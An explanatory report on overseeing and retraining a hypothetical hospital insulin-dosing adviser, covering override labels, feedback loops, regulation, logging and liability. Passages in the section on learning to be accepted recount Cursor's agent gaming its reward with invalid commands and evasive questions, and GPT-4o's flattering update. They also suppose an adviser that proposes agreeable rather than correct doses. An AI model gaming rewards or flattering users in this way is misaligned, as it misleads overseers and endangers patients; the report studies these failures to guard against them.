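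Filtering out records with poor data can affect some groups of patients more than others. Suppose 160 of 1,000 records come from patients with dementia, who often pull off their sensors, and half of those 160 contain poor data. If developers remove all 200 records with poor data, the share from patients with dementia falls from 16% to 10%. The model then has less evidence about people whose doses may be especially hard to judge. Where possible, developers should repair a record instead of removing it, for instance by using a laboratory result from the same hour. They should also count how many records they remove from each patient group.

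Clinicians can help with the filtering. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) describes a study in which 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers had ten minutes to improve the training data of a model that predicts diabetes. Half chose the variables and set credible limits for each one. The others could only review and approve automatic corrections. The model became more accurate for 84% of the first group and 67% of the second.

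Participants could retrain the model as often as they liked to raise the accuracy figure, so some of the gains may be due to luck. But both groups could do this and retrained about equally often, so the difference between them is more convincing than the gains themselves. The safest way for a hospital to check any filter is to use test cases that have not been filtered.

### Decisions are not truth

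The simplest labelling rule treats every accepted proposal as right and every overridden one as wrong. In the quarter when a panel judged all 1,000 proposals, nurses accepted 22 wrong doses and overrode 40 right ones, so this rule would produce 62 false labels, an error rate of about 6%. Ignoring the nurses' decisions and labelling every proposal "right" would produce only 82. Developers use the override labels to decide what to change in the model, and 40 of those 100 labels are false.

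Collecting more records would not solve this, because the false labels follow a pattern. Nurses overrode 35% of the proposals based on poor data, though only 25% were wrong. A model trained on their decisions would underestimate how often such proposals are right. Nurses also accepted 17 of the 32 wrong proposals based on good data, and training on those labels would lead the model to repeat the errors.

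Reason codes make the labels more useful, because only some overrides are criticisms of the model.

| Reason for the override | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Data wrong or missing | Leave out, or correct the reading and ask an expert for the right dose |
| Fact missing from the record | Leave out until the system has a field for that fact |
| Data right, proposal wrong | Use as a possible model error, after an expert has checked a sample |
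| Practical obstacle | Leave out, because the proposed dose may have been right |
| Patient's choice | Leave out, for the same reason |
| Other | Read the nurse's sentence and decide |

Developers can also use an audit to replace yes-or-no labels with probabilities. In this example, 64% of overridden proposals on poor data were wrong, compared with 50% on good data. Among accepted proposals, 4% were wrong on poor data and 2% on good data. A training method that accepts probabilities can therefore label an overridden proposal on poor data 0.64, where the simple rule would use 1. This corrects the totals but doesn't show which 17 of the 770 accepted proposals on good data were wrong. Identifying those requires an expert or a later outcome.

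When a nurse changes a dose the model suggested, the new dose is only one person's opinion, though it is tempting to train the model on it. The overseers of the g-AMIE chatbot made its diagnoses worse more often than they improved them, so training a model on their edits could have made it less accurate.

### Outcomes known only for the doses patients received

Outcomes can help reviewers judge a dose without relying on human opinion, but only if the patient received that dose. If the patient's glucose stays in range overnight, the dose was probably acceptable. When a nurse rejects a dose, nobody learns what it would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which doses have an observed outcome.

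Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the adviser's doses would cause low glucose if nurses gave all of them. The adviser makes 800 proposals for ordinary patients and 200 for frail ones.

| Patients | Proposals | Accepted | Low glucose after accepted doses | Low glucose if nurses gave every dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 720 (90%) | 18 | 20 |
| Frail | 200 | 100 (50%) | 20 | 40 |
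| All | 1,000 | 820 | 38 (4.6%) | 60 (6.0%) |

The log shows a rate of 4.6%, which is too low because nurses rejected many of the doses for frail patients. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each accepted case in proportion to how unlikely it was to be accepted:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ (*A*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of proposals. *A*ᵢ is 1 if the patient received the proposed dose and 0 otherwise, *Y*ᵢ is 1 if low glucose followed, and *e*ᵢ is the probability that nurses accept a proposal for that kind of patient. Each case of low glucose in a frail patient counts as two (1/0.5), and each case in an ordinary patient counts as 1.11 (1/0.9). The estimate is (18/0.9 + 20/0.5)/1,000, or 6.0%, which is correct.

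The method works only if nurses sometimes accept proposals for every kind of patient. If they reject every proposal for patients with kidney failure, *e* is zero and there are no outcomes to count. If they accept only 2%, each accepted case counts as 50, so one patient who does badly by chance can change the whole estimate.

The log must also contain whatever influenced both the nurse's decision and the outcome. Suppose half of the frail patients told their nurse that they had been waking up shaky, and the nurses rejected all of those proposals without recording why. The proposed doses would have caused low glucose in 35 of these 100 patients but only 5 of the other 100. The true total is still 60. The log shows only 5 cases among frail patients, and weighting doubles these to 10, so the estimate is 3.0%, half the true rate.

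Recording shakiness would reveal that the log has no outcomes for shaky patients given a proposed dose, but it would not supply those outcomes. Experts would have to judge the proposed doses for these patients instead. Where doctors consider two doses equally reasonable, a hospital could also choose between them at random, with ethical approval and the patient's consent. It would then know the exact probability of each choice.

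### When the model influences its own training data

The nurses' decisions also depend partly on what the adviser proposed. Suppose a group of patients needs 10 units and the adviser proposes 14. A nurse who moves three quarters of the way from the correct dose to the proposed one gives 13. If developers retrain on the doses that patients received, the next version proposes 13 and the nurse gives 12.25. The error shrinks by only a quarter each round, so after four rounds the adviser still proposes about 11.3 units. If nurses defer completely, the error never shrinks, and the log shows perfect agreement.

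In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated clinicians who sometimes let a model's prediction determine what they recorded. Some of the model's mistakes then became labels for its next version, so updating the model could make it worse.

A good model can also distort its own training data, because useful warnings change outcomes. Suppose the adviser warns of low glucose for 100 patients, 60 of whom would have had it without intervention. Nurses act on the warnings and prevent 45 cases, so the log shows low glucose in only 15 of the 100 patients. If developers retrain the model on this log, it will estimate the risk for such patients at 15%. If the warning threshold is 20%, the model will then stop warning about them, and nurses will no longer be prompted to prevent those 45 cases.

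Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the ability to recognise patients who are not at risk. Using one model can also weaken another. A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was built after a kidney injury model had begun influencing care. The size of these losses depends on assumptions about how often clinicians act on warnings and how well their actions work, so hospitals can't treat them as forecasts.

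Including the nurse's action in the training data helps the model separate patients who did well without help from those who did well because of it. But if nurses act on almost every warning, the log has hardly any cases without action, and the problem of selective labels returns. Developers can reduce the influence of earlier proposals by asking nurses, in a small random share of cases, to choose a dose before seeing the model's proposal, as in the test of over-reliance.

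### Learning to be accepted

Some developers train a model directly on whether users accept its output, without establishing whether that output is correct. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published in September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described how the company uses programmers' choices to accept or not for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

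In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

In a simplified version of the reward, showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects programmers' reactions and starts the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

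The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which benefits someone trying to concentrate. These figures do not show that the accepted code was any better.

An insulin adviser with the same reward could give worse advice while its acceptance rate rose. Suppose a patient needs a cut of 6 units, and nurses accept 6-unit cuts 40% of the time but 2-unit cuts 90% of the time. Proposing the 6-unit cut earns an average reward of 0.15, while proposing the 2-unit cut earns 0.65. The adviser would learn to propose the 2-unit cut, leaving the patient on 4 units too many.

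A programmer who accepts bad code may find out within minutes, when the program fails. A nurse usually won't see the effect of a dose until hours later, so her click is weaker evidence of whether the dose was right.

Measures taken after a user accepts a proposal are harder to satisfy with one that is merely agreeable. GitHub counts how many characters programmers accept and then keep, as well as the acceptance rate, according to *The road to better completions*. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar measure of whether edits by Cursor's coding agent stay in the code. In a comparison with live users, edits stayed 2.28% more often after real-time reinforcement learning, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

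The same account shows how a model can exploit the rules for choosing records. The developers had discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell until the developers changed the reward. An insulin adviser that can answer "more data needed" without penalty could likewise learn to give that answer for every difficult patient.

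OpenAI had a larger failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

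The case does not prove that the ratings alone caused the problem, because they were one of several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But it shows that ordinary tests can miss such a change. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users were pleased.

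### Testing the new version

For the same reason, a hospital should test a retrained adviser on adjudicated cases that developers did not use for training, rather than by how often it agrees with the nurses' past decisions. The cases should come from later dates and preferably from different patients. The experts should record an acceptable range for each dose, such as 8 to 10 units. If they record only that the old proposal of 14 was wrong, nobody can tell whether the new version's proposal of 11 is right.

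Suppose both versions work through 1,000 adjudicated cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 893 | 25 | 918 |
| Old version wrong | 37 | 45 | 82 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version makes 12 fewer errors, but chance could easily explain the difference. The versions differ on only 62 cases, and a split of 37 to 25 or wider would occur about one time in six if they were equally good. If these proportions held, the hospital would need about 1,800 cases before the difference became statistically significant.

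Even an improvement to the model could harm patients at first. The nurses missed 27% of the old version's errors, so 22 wrong doses got through. Suppose they still miss 27% of the 45 errors that both versions make, but miss 60% of the 25 new ones because they have learned to trust the adviser in those cases. Then 27 wrong doses get through (12 + 15), although the model makes fewer mistakes. Bansal and colleagues saw the same effect in their game.

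Developers should report new errors separately and show nurses some examples before the release. They can also run the new version in the background for a few weeks, storing its proposals without displaying them. This tests whether the new version works with live data, but not how nurses will respond to its proposals.

### Setting limits on updates in advance

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device usually needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That would be slow for software that its makers retrain every few months. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers describe future changes in their application, in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA reviews along with the device. They can then make those changes without applying again.

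National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current guidance to 18 August 2025. That guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their effects. A plan for the hypothetical insulin adviser might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the insulin adviser |
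|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | Retrain up to four times a year on records from adults who use the sensor types already approved |
| Modification Protocol | Test on 1,800 new adjudicated cases from several hospitals. Release only if total errors fall and errors in frail patients do not rise |
| Impact Assessment | Benefit: fewer wrong doses. Risk: errors that nurses do not expect. Precaution: examples for every ward before release |

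FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all of which must stay within the device's intended use. Retraining on new data of the same type can qualify. Extending an adviser designed for adults to children would normally need a new application. FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, but it notes their extra complexity and suggests setting fixed boundaries for the updates.

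The guidance is only a recommendation, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer releases it anyway, FDA can treat the device as unlawful and seize it. The guidance also recommends that the labelling disclose the plan to users and describe the changes made under it. This could help with update opacity if ward staff read the labelling.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published similar principles in August 2026. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) calls for "focused and bounded" plans with numerical pass marks set in advance. A plan should include a mechanism that stops the release of any change that misses these marks, and the manufacturer should record the failure. The plans are optional, and not every country accepts them. Rules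 for medical devices that use generative AI may also change, since FDA (2026) asked in August for comments on how to regulate them, including how to monitor them after release.

A plan can limit what changes and who approves it, but its value depends on the criteria a new version must meet. If the insulin adviser's plan counted nurses' overrides as errors, a version that had only learned to make proposals nurses accept would pass. The plan should require independent experts to decide which proposals are wrong.

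### Logging the new version and going back to the old one

Each release needs its own log entry. The entry should identify the previous version, the records used for training, the filters and labelling rules, the test results, the person who approved the release and the time each ward received it. If the manufacturer later recalls a batch of sensors, the hospital can then find every version trained on their readings.

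The hospital must also be able to return to the old version quickly. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A hospital can stop using its adviser sooner if nurses can still work out doses without it, so it should keep them in practice.

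Restoring the old model alone may not be enough, because it also needs the thresholds, screen and data format that went with it. If the hospital has since replaced its records software, the old model may misread the new format. The hospital should rehearse the whole procedure in advance and decide what would trigger a return to the old model, such as any seriously harmful dose that the old model would not have proposed, or a sudden doubling of the override rate. A doubling of the override rate would justify a pause while someone investigates, since the nurses could be wrong.

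Restoring an earlier version of the model does not undo the doses that patients have already received under the faulty one. Staff can use the version number in each decision record to find those patients and check them. Developers should also mark the decisions that nurses made under the faulty version, or the next round of training may bring its errors back.

Often it is better not to retrain the model. If a sensor is faulty, the hospital should replace it, and if nurses keep overriding doses because the pen delivers only whole units, a rounding rule is enough. Retraining also makes little sense when reliable examples are scarce. At the European Central Bank, the main obstacle for most types of error was that the history of corrections was too short. A hospital with 30 adjudicated errors and thousands of unchecked clicks is in a similar position, and an expert would do more good by judging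 another 200 cases than by supervising a new version.

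## Using the log to settle who is responsible

After a hospital withdraws a faulty version of its adviser, it still has to account for the doses patients received under that version. If a dose injured someone, the developer, the hospital and the nurse may each blame the others. With the decision record, they can at least argue from the same facts.

### One overdose, question by question

Suppose that on a Saturday evening the hypothetical adviser proposes raising a patient's basal insulin from 12 to 16 units, and the nurse accepts after 50 seconds. At 4 a.m. the patient has a seizure, and her glucose is dangerously low at 38 mg/dL. An investigator opens the complete record and works through five questions.

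The data was incomplete. The saved input contains 78% of the expected readings but only 34% of the night ones, and none from after 2 a.m. Readings are missing because the ward's wireless network went down at that hour every night, according to the system events.

The nurse saw a green mark because the indicator measured completeness over the whole record and passed anything above 70%. The history of threshold changes shows that an earlier version had checked the night readings separately. The developer removed that check after the hospital asked for fewer warnings, and did not test the change on adjudicated cases.

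Experts who don't know about the seizure judge whether the proposal was wrong. They conclude that the readings could not support any increase, so the adviser should have withheld its proposal. This question needs a separate answer because insulin carries some risk even at a sensible dose. If the experts had found 16 units reasonable, the seizure might have been nobody's fault.

Could the nurse have known? The patient had told the day staff that she was waking up shaky, but they wrote it in a chart that the adviser's screen doesn't display. The nurse had also learned in training that a green mark needed no further check.

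She had the authority to reject the dose, but she may not have had enough time to check it. The log shows that she had 26 proposals to review in the 40 minutes before her medication round, or about 92 seconds for each. If a proper check of the chart takes three minutes, she needed 78 minutes.

| Question | Answer here | Points towards | What would change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the data bad? | Yes, the network failed | Hospital | A faulty sensor would point to its manufacturer |
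| Was that shown? | No | Developer and hospital | A red mark would point towards the nurse |
| Was the proposal wrong? | Yes | Developer | A reasonable dose might leave nobody at fault |
| Could she have known? | Only from another program | Hospital | If the patient had told her directly, the nurse |
| Time and authority? | Authority, but too little time | Hospital | A quiet evening with two proposals would point towards the nurse |

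The investigator can also check how other nurses in the same position respond to this proposal when it appears as a seeded case. If about half of them accept it, the hospital can expect the same accident again whoever is on duty. A common habit can still be careless, but disciplining one nurse would not fix it.

These answers divide responsibility in a practical sense, and the law may divide it differently.

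### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates the safety of AI systems and doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient, but it affects what evidence will exist. It divides duties between the provider, usually the developer that sells the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help monitor the system after sale and in use. Providers must work out for themselves which events those are. Even the stricter minimum for remote biometric identification doesn't require a record of what the people who verified a result saw or how long they looked.

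The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. It requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They concern what an overseer is able to do, so a system could meet them without recording her actions.

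The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital itself to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". The article doesn't mention time, but a hospital that allowed 92 seconds for a three-minute check would struggle to show it had provided that support. To the extent that the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That duty could well cover readings that disappear every night because of the ward's network.

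Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets the same minimum for providers. Other EU or national law can change the period.

None of these four articles expressly requires a record of each decision to accept, modify or reject a proposal. The best argument that the Act requires one anyway is that a hospital can hardly monitor a supervised adviser without knowing what its overseers decide, which would make their decisions relevant events under Article 12. A regulator might accept this argument, and the draft logging standards give it some support by treating human intervention as a trigger for an entry. But a provider could also read the Act as requiring a record of little more than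 faults, inputs and outputs.

A log like that would leave most of the investigator's questions unanswered. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission discussion platform Futurium, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing what it looked like at a particular decision. It raises the question of whether an organisation could still reconstruct an override six months later, which is also when the Act's minimum retention period would let the hospital delete the log.

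### When the rules start to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for many systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The later date would apply to an insulin adviser that needs an outside assessment as a medical device. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. Cooley, a law firm, says stand-alone systems got the longer delay mainly because technical standards were late.

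Guidance written before July 2026 may therefore give the wrong deadline. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings et al., 2026), a guide for hospitals published in June, uses August 2026 as the deadline. It cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, so many hospitals probably need the extra time.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Cooley adds that a developer may keep selling units of an existing model as long as the design stays materially the same.

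This matters for adaptive systems because it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change. The preamble to the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", and the Act's definition of that term excludes changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start. An adviser sold in early 2028 and retrained only within an approved plan might therefore stay outside the logging rules for years. A hospital that wants decision records should require them in the purchase contract instead of waiting for the Act.

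### When the patient sues the developer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The patient must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is on someone else's computer.

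Under the directive, if the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and it must have the power to protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, but the defendant may rebut this. In the overdose case, the patient could support her claim with the seizure, the dose and the missing readings, and ask for the history of the threshold change.

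The duty to disclose falls on the defendant, usually the developer, but the hospital may hold the log, and the patient would then need some other legal route to it. A developer that recorded very little also has little to disclose. The court can still presume a defect in that case if proving one is excessively difficult for the patient and she shows that a defect is likely. This is harder for her than relying on a record that shows a green mark over a third of the night's readings.

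The nurse's acceptance does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and the act of a third party together cause the damage, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. But when patients oversee their own treatment, as the users of the ABC4D mealtime adviser did, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured patient was also at fault. The court could then use a log of what the screen displayed to decide how much the patient receives.

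The directive also covers products that change after sale. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning. The manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later if the cause was a software update within its control. A hospital that substantially modifies an adviser outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. Hospitals that retrain a purchased model on their own logs should get legal advice before using the retrained model on patients.

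Six months is too short a time to keep logs, because an injured person has three years to begin a claim, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. An overall limit of ten years normally applies. If the patient learns of the threshold change a year after her seizure, she can sue until four years after the seizure. A hospital that kept its log for only the six-month minimum would have deleted the record three and a half years before that deadline.

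How well a log can settle who is responsible will vary by country. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts, and the remaining twelve had none. Some countries plan new disclosure rules, while others intend to rely at least partly on their existing procedures.

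The directive covers defective products, so a claim that the hospital gave its nurse too little time still depends on national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have let courts order users of high-risk systems, as well as providers, to disclose evidence. That would have made it easier to obtain logs held by hospitals. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Jahangir (2026) talks to one of the Socialist members in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute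 to a system.

### Stricter records in medicine factories

Drug manufacturers have worked with more explicit rules for decades. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that FDA rules require. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that give the date and time of every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and manufacturers must keep the trail at least as long as the record. A signed record must show what the signature means, such as review or approval.

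These rules would capture an operator's approval of a batch and any later change to it. It is less clear whether they would capture the operator's rejection of a software suggestion, because a rejection may not create or alter any required record.

The EU's equivalent is Annex 11 to its guide on good manufacturing practice. The 2011 version recommends using a risk assessment to consider whether a system needs an audit trail, and requires a documented reason when someone changes or deletes important data. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision for comment, with more detailed requirements for recording who changed what, when and why. It published a draft of a new Annex 22, on AI, at the same time.

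Draft Annex 22 comes closer to requiring a record of the decision. If a manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision with its help, the draft calls for records of the human part of the process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. For critical tasks, the draft also rules out models that keep learning during use, so a factory would have to freeze each version between updates.

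The medicines rules show that regulators can ask for a record of who made a decision, when, and why, without making the work impossible. But the rules don't apply to a nurse choosing a dose on a ward. The nurse's patient may need insulin immediately, whereas a factory can hold a batch until someone has signed for it.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives the main objection to using a log to settle who is responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a failure that person had little control over.

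A decision log could make this worse. It records the nurse's staff code, her click and the number of seconds she took. Her manager's decision about staffing happened months earlier in a meeting, and the developer's decision about the threshold may be in an email. An investigator who reads only the log can easily prove that the nurse approved the dose, but that account is badly incomplete because it leaves out the manager and the developer.

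But the same log can also clear her. With it, she can prove that the mark was green and that she had no time, which she could otherwise only claim. Whether the log helps or hurts her case depends largely on what the hospital chose to record, so it should include the length of the queue, the number of staff on duty, and every change to a threshold with the name of the person who approved it.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 suggests that even good records may not settle who is responsible. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while driving itself, with an operator at the wheel who was supposed to step in. Records from a video service and a camera inside the car supported the conclusion that the operator had been looking at a phone. The car's data showed that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never identified her as a pedestrian.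 The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Investigators had good evidence about both Uber and the operator, but only the operator was convicted. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, whose conduct was a serious failure, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

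### What jurors think of an override

A nurse who rejects a proposal also leaves evidence that could be used against her. If the adviser was right and the patient comes to harm, the log will show that she dismissed a correct warning.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how jurors might judge this. They asked 1,334 American adults to read a short account of a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The accounts differed only in their details about AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

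| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, and half of its findings are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look clearly worse in both cases. Sharing the AI's mistake made no significant difference compared with using no AI. So the fear of blame that could push a nurse to accept more advice has some basis.

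Learning that half of the AI's findings were false alarms helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, this is a reason to store the AI's known error rate for similar cases with each decision, because a court that sees only one correct warning can't tell whether the AI also gave many false ones.

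The percentages do not predict trial results, because each participant read a short description alone, while real jurors hear experts and both sides' lawyers and reach a verdict together. The comparison between conditions is more useful because participants were randomly assigned to the versions they read.

### Does being answerable make people check?

Some organisations may hope that a log will improve decisions simply because people know they may have to explain themselves. Early experiments gave this some support. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tried accountability as a remedy in two groups of people and reported an improvement among those who saw themselves as accountable.

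*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that the benefit depends on what people are held accountable for, so a hospital that questions nurses only about slow decisions has no reason to expect it.

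The result was weaker among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. When the researchers looked again at the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking.

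Later work has not settled the question. Wilkins points out in a thesis that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to automation. In one experiment with an AI-based decision dashboard, telling people that the system could make errors led them to check its output more thoroughly, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not.

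That is only one experiment, and a sentence on a screen is much milder than having to justify a decision to a colleague. But the result agrees with the pilot study, and a message about the system's errors gives people something to look for. For a nurse, "this adviser often proposes too much insulin when night readings are missing" is probably more useful than "you are responsible for this dose".

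The design of the system can also change how responsible people feel. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people online estimate price categories with help from an AI system, which explained its suggestions to some of them. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one. The explanations directly reduced these mistakes, but they also increased trust in the system's competence and led people to place more of the responsibility on it, both of which were associated with more mistakes.

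Matschak and colleagues measured trust and responsibility but did not control them, so the second path is less certain than the first. The participants also risked little by being wrong, and they were combining the AI's advice with their own estimates, not supervising a system that could harm patients. The study still gives hospitals a reason to ask nurses who they think is responsible for a dose, before and after a new explanation appears on the screen.

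In most of these experiments, someone was going to look at the results. A log gives nurses little reason to check more carefully once they learn that nobody reads it. A hospital that wants accountability to improve checking should regularly discuss a few decisions with nurses, including good ones, and measure whether they then tell right proposals from wrong ones more accurately.

### What the patient can see

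The patient who had the seizure may want to know what happened without suing anyone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* describes a right to an explanation, but it would probably not help her. The right covers decisions based on the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency. An insulin adviser that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list. Dennstädt and colleagues tell hospitals to explain the AI's role to affected people on request, which is good practice, but Article 86 does not require it for such devices.

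People who do have the right can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful. They can't demand the decision record itself. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but under the amended timetable the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then.

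Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the insulin patient can ask the hospital for a copy of her personal data, and the hospital must normally respond within a month. The copy should include her readings and the doses proposed and given, but it might not name everyone who looked at her record. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why employees had consulted his data. He was entitled to their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and only if the employees' own rights were taken into account.

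A raw copy of the record may not help the patient much, because an entry such as "Thresholds 7, amber below 70%" means nothing to someone who has never seen the screen. The hospital could add a short account: "The adviser proposed 16 units. It had almost no readings from the second half of the night, but the screen showed no warning. The nurse accepted the proposal." The patient should receive this account as well as the data, because the hospital chooses what the account mentions and may itself be at fault.

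The nurse can make her own request, since her decision times and staff code are her personal data. She should also ask for the number of proposals in her queue that evening and the history of the threshold. Those may not count as her personal data, so the hospital should agree in advance to give them to any member of staff whose decision it investigates.
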